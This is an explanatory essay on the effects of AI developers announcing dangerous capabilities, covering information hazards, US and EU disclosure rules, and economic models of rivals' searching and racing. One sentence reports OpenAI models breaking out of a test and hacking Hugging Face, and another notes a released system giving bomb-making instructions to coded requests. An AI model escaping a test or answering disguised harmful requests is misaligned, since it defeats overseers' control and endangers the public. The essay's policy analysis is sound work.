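# Publicizing dangerous AI capabilities: effects on rivals, recruits and regulators

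## What a capability announcement reveals, and to whom

A capability announcement is an AI developer's public statement or demonstration that its system can do something useful to attackers, such as find exploitable flaws in software, help someone make a biological weapon, or weaken the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages. Developers publish these announcements in blog posts, research papers and system cards (reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks). The system may already be on sale, or the developer may be holding it back, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations.

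People disagree about whether companies should announce dangerous AI capabilities. Supporters see an announcement as a warning that gives governments and software makers time to prepare. Critics see it as advertising, or as a tip to rivals and criminals that a certain kind of attack has become possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that last danger an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Who is right depends on what people do with the news, which depends on how much they can learn from it.

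### One sentence and its readers

In a hypothetical case, a developer writes on its website, "Our unreleased model can find serious, unknown flaws in hospital software," and adds nothing else.

Engineers at a competing company learn from the announcement that the capability is achievable with current technology. Before, they risked spending money on something nobody could do yet, and that risk is now smaller. They will probably run a similar test on their own models, and may find that one of them could do it all along. Foreign intelligence services learn the same things, and also that a particular company has trained parameters worth stealing.

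The announcement gives criminals neither the model nor a list of flaws, but it does give them a reason to look. They learn that hospital software apparently contains serious zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and that fixes may be on the way. Hospitals and their suppliers learn the same thing and are in much the same position, because nobody can repair a flaw knowing only that one exists. In coordinated disclosure, by contrast, the finder privately tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, so defenders already have the details when attackers learn of it.

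After a capability announcement, a regulator has grounds to ask questions and knows which company to ask. Investors see a sign of a technical lead, and perhaps of future lawsuits. Job candidates learn where advanced work is being done and get a hint of how the employer behaves when it finds something dangerous. A rival's engineers can at least test their own models, but investors and candidates can check very little, and a company with a weak model could publish the same announcement for free. Withholding a finished product is more persuasive because it costs revenue. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that makes a claim credible because it would be too expensive for someone whose claim was false.

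Outsiders rely on capability announcements because they have little other information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside these labs. Even basic research data are scarce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that laboratories rarely share their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before later training shapes its behaviour. He published Anthropic's figures in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's a month earlier.

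### Existence, direction and method

Readers can learn three kinds of information from a capability announcement. Existence information is the fact that something can be done. Direction information is hints about where, or by what kind of approach, it can be done. Method information is the steps, code, data or model needed to do it. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, gives away the method in full, even if nobody at the company writes it down.

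The sentence about hospital software contains some direction as well as existence information. The word "hospital" narrows the search for anyone who wants to find the flaws without the model. "Unreleased" suggests that the company's older models could not do this, so a rival may guess that the latest round of training produced the capability.

A company can reveal details that seem harmless but narrow what others have to search through, even if it publishes nothing about its method. For example, a spokesperson might tell a journalist that the test took a weekend, that the company had not trained the model for security work, and that it is grateful to a named supplier of patient-record systems for its quick response. From the first detail, a foreign agency can estimate how many such searches a well-funded team could run in a year. The second is probably the most useful to competitors, who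 now know that general programming skill was enough and can drop any plan to build a specialized system. From the third, criminals learn which product to examine.

Describing what a report omits can also reveal confidential information. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it found some of the removals hard to describe clearly without disclosing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out. Anyone trying to describe a gap in a report on hacking or biology would face the same problem.

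How much each layer matters also depends on the reader. An expert team with plenty of computing power may need only the direction to work out the rest, while a beginner may fail even with the full method.

### Why developers have these findings at all

Developers mostly discover dangerous abilities by testing for them before release, because they cannot decide what safeguards a model needs without knowing what it can do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes this testing as a necessary part of risk assessment. Its list of abilities to test includes chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

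In an uplift study, researchers compare how well two groups of people do on a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack, when only one group has access to the model. The difference, called uplift, is a better guide to danger than the model's score on an exam, because a model may score well and still add little to what people can find elsewhere.

Test results have consequences when they show that a model has crossed a threshold in its developer's safety framework. The framework sets out which abilities would make a model too risky to handle in the ordinary way, and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, along with similar documents from Meta and xAI. Suppose the invented developer's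 framework has a threshold for finding serious software flaws without human help. Once testers report that the model has crossed it, the company must add safeguards or delay the release, and then explain the change to customers who were expecting a product.

A test that finds a harmful ability is more informative than one that finds none. Song and colleagues judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. In one case they mention, outsiders discovered only after a system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions in response to coded requests. So a developer's silence about an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

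Testers have to work to bring out a model's abilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in part, defines this work, known as elicitation, as technical effort to enhance a model's abilities systematically, so that testers can measure the full range of what it could do. A careful account of such a test is therefore also a set of instructions for making the model more dangerous, and some of them may work on other companies' models. Song and colleagues think a company or country may well find it in its own interest to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share".

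### What the law makes developers publish

Until recently, developers published risk findings voluntarily. California changed that with Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law is largely meant to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting, and that the law is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it.

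California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework with thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they can include in a system card. Catastrophic risk here means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this wording. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as one of several ways for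 developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement of the underlying law from August 2, 2026 |
| Training computation that brings a model in | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^25 operations (a presumption) |
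| For the public | summary of risk assessments and their results, at deployment | the same | summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| For the authority | confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | the same | full model report, when the model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

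The two American laws require a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending it to an outside tester does not count. A developer that keeps a model in-house therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it, and the sentence about hospital software was voluntary. However, both laws forbid a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, released or not, unless it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. On that wording, a company that exaggerated a catastrophic danger to impress investors could be in as much trouble as one that hid it. In New York, the penalty for a large developer can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

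Neither state requires developers to publish information about their methods. A developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each removal and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The limit on what it must describe matters because METR has encountered removals that it could hardly describe.

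The EU code goes further in separating the audiences. A developer that signs it gives the regulator, the European AI Office, a model report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report describes how testers elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also covers any newly found scaling laws or designs that point to better ways of building models. Much of this is direction and method information that a competitor or a foreign agency would want. The public version is a summary, from which the developer removes anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. This division seems sensible, though protecting the information then also depends on the AI Office's own security.

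These duties have gaps. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold in California and New York counts later fine-tuning as well as original training, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure does too. If so, one of the most capable models in the world can fall outside the American publication rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

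AI safety laws can also fail to cover incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

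Another weakness is that developers write most of these disclosures themselves, as Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checks. Its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026 that adds new risk-reporting duties, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The bill that reached him required independent auditors to examine developers' safety practices every year, as Edinger (2026) reported in June in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. In most places, though, developers still largely choose what outsiders hear about a dangerous ability, and how soon.

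### Four questions for the evidence

Whether publicizing a dangerous AI capability does good or harm depends partly on whether the news speeds up rivals and whether it moves governments to act. The obvious measure of the effect on rivals is replication lag, the time between an announcement and another party showing the same capability, but a short lag may only mean that the rival was close to developing the capability already. Governments act when they change a law, a budget or an order, and officials can express alarm without doing any of these.

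To find out whether an announcement brings a company investment, customers or recruits, researchers have to separate the effect of the danger claim from the effect of having a better model, since the two usually arrive together. Whether the news helps attackers more than defenders may well depend on the danger. A software maker can often issue a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer.

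## Why knowing that something is possible can help others do it

News of a competitor's success can remove a team's doubt that something is possible, even if the team learns nothing about the method. This is the main argument for treating the news itself as dangerous. The argument's strength depends on how much the team doubted beforehand and how much the same news helps people trying to prevent harm.

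### Bostrom's types of information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of true information partly by the form in which it is communicated. Five of the types it describes matter for capability announcements.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous without such details if a well-prepared developer can work them out alone, and this is called an idea hazard. Bostrom counted demonstrations as idea hazards because showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will succeed. Revealing how a capability was built therefore mostly creates data hazards, while revealing that it exists or what general direction led to it creates idea hazards.

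An attention hazard can arise even when everything relevant is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and developed its own. Later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

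A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as the way a successful firm organizes its work. A developer may create one by describing how it set up its hacking tests. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person or company taking it, for example that the company has a model worth stealing.

Bostrom warned that trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a memoir he found rather dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

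Bostrom's paper catalogues information hazards but leaves open how common or serious each one is and how it compares with the benefits of openness. The hazard of revealing that a capability is possible depends on what a rival would have done without that information.

### A rival deciding whether to search

Suppose a company is considering developing a capability. Each half-year of work costs $12 million, and success is worth $100 million. Nobody at the company knows whether the capability is feasible with current technology. Each half-year of work has a 30% chance of success if it is feasible and no chance if it isn't.

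Let *p* be the company's belief that the capability is feasible. The expected return on the next half-year of work is *p* × 0.3 × 100, or 30*p*, which exceeds the cost of 12 only while *p* is above 0.4. Looking further ahead doesn't change this rule, because failures can only lower *p*. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) proves a continuous-time version of this result, in which a firm searching alone should quit once its belief falls to the cost divided by the product of the success rate and the prize.

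Bayes' rule determines how fast the belief falls. A half-year's work fails with probability 0.7 if the capability is feasible and with certainty if it isn't, so after a failure the new belief is

0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 1 − *p*).

A rival that sees a 0.2 probability that the capability is feasible never begins, since it would pay 12 for an expected return of 6. A rival that starts at 0.6 lowers its estimate to 0.51, then 0.42, then 0.34 as three half-year attempts fail, and gives up after eighteen months. This may be a mistake, because even when the capability is feasible, three attempts in a row fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

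Now suppose another company announces the capability and everyone believes it. Both rivals' beliefs rise to 1 and stay there however often they fail. Another half-year of searching therefore always has an expected return of 30 for a cost of 12, so both search until they succeed, which takes 20 months on average.

A rival that starts with a 0.95 probability that the capability is feasible would need ten failures, or five years, to become pessimistic enough to quit. By then, it would almost certainly have succeeded if success were possible. The table shows each rival's chance of success within three years if the capability is feasible.

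| Initial belief | Behaviour without the news | Chance of success without the news | Chance if it hears the news on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never starts | 0% | 88% |
| 0.6 | quits after three failures | 66% | 88% |
| 0.95 | searches for the full three years | 88% | 88% |

Knowing that something is possible matters most to rivals that doubt it can be done or are about to quit, and hardly at all to those already convinced. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, Choi (1991) summed up the doubter's reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" and suggested that this effect might help explain why firms shelve some of their innovations.

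A rival that is already convinced the capability is feasible can still gain from a hint about which direction to search. If the hint raises its chance of success per half-year from 0.3 to 0.5, the average search shortens from 20 months to 12. A weak team whose chance is only 0.1 would spend 12 for an expected return of 10, even if it knew for certain that the capability was feasible, so the news alone gives it no reason to start.

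Real announcements are not fully believable. Suppose a company is three times as likely to make an announcement if the capability is feasible as it is if the capability isn't. A rival that gave feasibility a probability of 0.2 then raises it to 0.43, pays for half a year of work, fails, lowers it to 0.34 and stops. If the announcement is ten times as likely, the rival raises its estimate to 0.71 and continues for two years before stopping. Better evidence therefore makes an announcement more useful to rivals as well as to the public. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly warns people who find weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders that showing in practice that a weakness could lead to a biological threat may create a greater information hazard than describing it in theory.

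Rivals also learn from each other's failures. In Awaya and Krishna's model, two firms that can see neither has succeeded lose confidence twice as fast as one firm alone. With the numbers above, their belief falls from 0.6 to 0.42 in one half-year instead of two. A company that succeeds and keeps quiet might therefore mislead its rivals into quitting early. But rivals can't rely on silence as evidence of failure. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes a game in which a player hides its lack of success so that the other will keep experimenting. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) shows that when all players can see each other's results, each is tempted to leave the experimenting to the others, so they experiment too little overall.

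AI is probably lowering the cost of searching. If a half-year cost 3 instead of 12, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and the rival at 0.2 would start without any announcement. Some searches in mathematics already look this cheap. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture after OpenAI told it not to give up. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, describes a similar method, in which the user asks for a breakthrough and returns every few hours to urge the model to keep looking. When attempts are cheap, doubt deters fewer people, but searchers still have to choose among many possible targets, so an announcement may help them more by drawing attention to a target than by proving it feasible.

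### If others would find it anyway

A common reply is that rivals would soon have made the discovery themselves. AI companies use similar methods and hardware, so several may reach a capability at about the same time. If they are all close and already confident that the capability is possible, they would learn little from an announcement.

Near-simultaneous results are weak evidence that knowing something is possible can help others do it, because news of one team's work may have prompted the other's. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a $1 million prize. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related problems, hastily published their own results alongside a complaint by Buckmaster, as Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes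 Millennium Prize Problem*. The next day Willison quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Such a rumour contains no method and doesn't establish that a solution exists.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication does less harm when attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. But they think researchers should disregard the possibility that someone else will publish soon and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, everyone could justify publishing by saying that others were about to. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but it is less persuasive for a company that knows a competitor will announce the same capability next week, because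 staying silent would give defenders only one more week to prepare.

Shevlane and Dafoe also object to judging the danger only by the most capable attackers. A government with its own AI researchers may learn nothing from a publication that is very useful to a smaller group. They argue that the people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. In the search model, news that a capability exists is similarly of no use to a rival already convinced it is possible or to a team too weak to act on it.

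Lewis and colleagues draw a related distinction in biology between skilled and unskilled attackers. Scientists can share an easily discovered danger fairly widely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because those attackers probably know about it already. But when there are many unskilled attackers, publicity can be risky even if experts would find the danger obvious, because many of these attackers would never have thought of it. The argument that any expert could have worked it out is therefore reassuring only when experts are the main threat.

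### What defenders gain

An announcement can also warn people who would otherwise be unprepared. Shevlane and Dafoe think a warning about a particular weakness is most useful when a system has many hidden ones. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already.

A warning also has to lead to some protection. Shevlane and Dafoe think coordinated disclosure of software flaws often helps defenders, because fixes are quick and can go out automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and said the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the master-key system. Some viruses still have no vaccine. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better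 bunker.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and employees can't easily stop recognizing colleagues by their voices.

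That conclusion doesn't fully apply to AI systems that find software flaws, because defenders have their best tools in software. But a fix removes only one flaw, and an attacker with such a system can go on to look for the next. Even without the details, a hospital's supplier can hire more staff, install updates faster and ask the developer for access to the system. These measures may help considerably if the announcement comes months before attackers have the same capability.

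Withholding details can also do harm, as Lewis and colleagues illustrate with a case from 2013. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no treatment existed. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. It also delayed tests by other laboratories, which eventually contradicted the original claims, including the one about antitoxins, and showed that the threat was smaller than it had seemed.

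An AI company that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the method can still help others develop it, because they now know it is possible. The announcement may also lead defenders to spend money on the wrong danger. Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between full publication and full secrecy, such as checking the identity of everyone who receives the details. A developer could follow this advice by letting a few outside experts test its claim before making any public statement.

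### When several companies have the same secret

Even if most companies decide that an announcement would do more harm than good, a single company that disagrees can still make it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful disclosures too likely even when everyone involved means well.

Suppose four companies independently discover the same capability, and announcing it would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each company estimates this value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and announces the capability if its estimate is positive. A single company has about a 16% chance of announcing. The chance that none of the four announces is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so the chance that at least one does is also about 50%. With ten companies, that chance rises to 82%.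 In general, if *V* is the true value, *N* the number of companies and *F* the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one company announces is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If the announcement would instead be beneficial, with a value of +1, at least one of the four will almost certainly make it. A company unsure whether to issue a warning can therefore give some weight to the others' ability to issue it.

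Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each party should disclose only if it estimates the value of doing so to be above zero by some margin. If the values of possible disclosures are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimate of 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. In the four-company example, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of the harmful announcement from 50% to 9%. A vote that required three of the companies to agree would cut it to about 1%. But the companies would have to tell one another what they had found in order to vote, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the information may be the act in dispute. They suggest that a party could instead imagine how the others would vote.

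Critics point out that people who acted alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They respond that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, gives the historical record more weight and defends acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another reply, objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however rational. The threshold calculation supports that objection because it shows that parties who allow for the curse can greatly reduce it.

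How far the curse applies to AI companies depends on two of the model's assumptions. The first is that the companies' errors are independent. Companies that hire from the same small group of people and read the same arguments may well make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful announcement would stay at 16% however many companies there were. The second is that everyone cares only about the common good. If the prospect of investment or publicity led each of the four companies to overrate an announcement by 0.5, the chance that at least one would make it would rise from 50% to 77%.

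## What models and an experiment predict about rivals' reactions

An announcement changes a doubtful rival's plans only to the extent that the rival believes it. Rivals who believe it also learn how far ahead or behind they are, which may change how fast and how carefully they work.

### What makes a claim believable

Suppose a company would gain $50 million of extra business if customers and investors believed its model could find serious software flaws. Companies with and without such a model would want this money, so an announcement needs a costly signal to support it.

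Let *B* be the benefit of belief. Let *c*₁ be what some supporting action costs a company that has the capability, and *c*₀ what it costs a company that lacks it. The action makes the claim believable if

*c*₁ < *B* < *c*₀.

The left half of the condition means that an honest company is willing to take the action, and the right half means that a bluffer isn't. An expensive action can still fail this condition. A $30 million advertising campaign costs both companies the same, so both would run it and the audience couldn't tell them apart.

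Withholding a product fails this test when it is the only evidence. If the capable company could have earned $40 million by selling its model, withholding costs it that amount, which is less than $50 million, so it is willing. But a bluffer has no product to sell, so claiming to withhold one costs it nothing, whereas the test requires the bluffer to face the higher cost. Withholding becomes informative only when outsiders already know that the product exists and would sell. Even then, it is better evidence of the company's attitude to the danger than of the capability, and a company short of computing power might have delayed the product anyway.

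Outside testing can separate capable companies from bluffers if the testers are accurate. Suppose a test costs $5 million in fees, staff time and the risk of leaks, and passing it brings a gain of $50 million. A capable company would take the test, but a bluffer would stay away because it would pay the same $5 million and fail. If the testers wrongly passed one bluffer in ten, a bluffer's expected gain would be $5 million, equal to the cost of the test, and a higher error rate would make bluffing profitable. The testers also have to be free to publish a failure, or a company could try several testers and mention only the one it passed.

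Penalties for false statements also make bluffing more expensive, but New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is small compared with a benefit of $50 million. Fear that customers will discover the bluff is probably a stronger deterrent.

### What silence reveals

Once a company can prove what its model does, people can also learn something from its decision not to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed this in 1981 for sellers who can hide evidence but can't fake it. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a firm's officers showing an investor audited accounts, a reviewed earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A sensible investor also wonders what the officers left out.

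Suppose companies' models have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 on an outside test, and customers pay more for higher scores. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume an average score of 50. Any company that scored above 50 would therefore publish. Customers would then assume that the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only a company that scored 0 had no reason to publish. Customers would therefore be right to treat silence as a sign of a low score.

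This result fails if publishing is costly. If it costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, companies with scores below some threshold *t* stay silent. Their average score is *t*/2, so a company exactly at the threshold gains *t* − *t*/2 by publishing. That gain must equal the cost of 10 points, so the threshold is 20.

It also fails if customers don't know whether a company has tested its model. A company with a poor result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that has no result to publish. If half the companies have no result and the scores are spread as before, every tested company that scored below about 41 stays silent.

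A developer's silence about dangerous capabilities is also hard to interpret because audiences disagree about what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test may attract investors and alarm a regulator. A company that cares more about the regulator's reaction will publish a low score and hide a high one. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning a race can also discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way. The company with the most to reveal may then disclose the least, so outsiders can't safely infer from a leading developer's silence that its models are harmless.

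### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how such information affects safety. In its simplest version, two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

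A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams at full enmity have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and each knows both numbers, the laggard drops all safety and scores 0.8. It gets nothing if the leader wins, whether or not the leader's AI is safe, so to it any chance of winning is worth any risk. The leader has to match the laggard's score, which limits its safety level to 0.2 and makes the risk of disaster 0.8. If the lead were 0.9, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.9, and the risk would be 0.1.

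With less enmity, the laggard also gains something if the leader wins safely. If the leader wins with safety *s*₁, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The laggard stops cutting its own safety, *s*₂, once winning would be worth no more than that, so *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁. The leader still has to match the laggard's score, so *s*₁ equals its lead plus *s*₂. Substituting for *s*₂ gives *s*₁ as the lead divided by *e*. When *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

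Armstrong and colleagues compared this race with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which neither team knows its own or its rival's. The table shows the risk of disaster in each case when both capabilities are random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. The higher the maximum, the more winning depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
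|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. But most of the added danger appears when teams learn their own capabilities, which AI companies do whenever they test their models. Learning the rival's capability as well leaves the risk unchanged in the first row, raises it by about 8 percentage points in the second, and lowers it by 14 points in the third. The model therefore supports a weaker case against announcing capabilities than against developers knowing their own, which they cannot do without. The model also omits the case where one team announces its capability and the other keeps quiet, which is how most announcements begin.

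### When the better team can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If a team leads by a score of *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the better team wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. If *m* is low, a team that cuts safety gains little, so teams rarely do it.

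Publicizing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the teams are. Teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, because the laggard can't catch up by taking risks and the leader doesn't need to take them, but they cut safety to get in front if they discover they are close. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous with public capabilities than with private ones when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that.

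They associate low values of *m* with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high values with technology that improves on an existing design. Races between AI companies that train successive models by similar methods may be closer to the decisive kind, though nobody has measured *m* for them.

Their historical cases show how hard the model is to test. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claim. But when the Soviet Union proved a different capability in 1957, by launching the satellite Sputnik, the United States also sped up, and launched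 its own satellite four months later. The model predicts a race both when a laggard has only private estimates of a large gap and when a small gap is public, so it can explain both reactions and is hard to refute with a few cases.

Other assumptions change the effect of the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which states can delay using a technology while they learn to make it safer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap in this model raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The high-enmity result is the opposite of the one for the teams with leads of 0.2 and 0.9. In *Information in risky technology races*, a plain-language summary of their own results, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

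### When rivals can respond

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch one another for years and change course, which gives openness a new benefit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

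If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they hold development to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. Between these extremes, either outcome is stable. The slower one can last because each firm expects that if it speeds up, the other will start racing as soon as it notices.

This threat weakens when firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's models stay hidden for six months before release. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. They conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

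Regular measurements by outsiders would serve this purpose better than occasional announcements of striking results. An announcement would show rivals that the company had reached a certain point, but not whether it had kept to the agreed pace or what else it was holding back.

Sharing the findings themselves could have a larger effect. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), no laboratory can get ahead if all of them immediately publish every capability finding. Each also bears all the danger that its own research adds, because its discoveries immediately advance everyone's models. The laboratories therefore slow down to the speed they would have chosen together. In the paper's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with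 a 75% probability of catastrophe. At the coordinated speed, they take 69 months and the probability is about 4%. These figures rest on assumptions from a published scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

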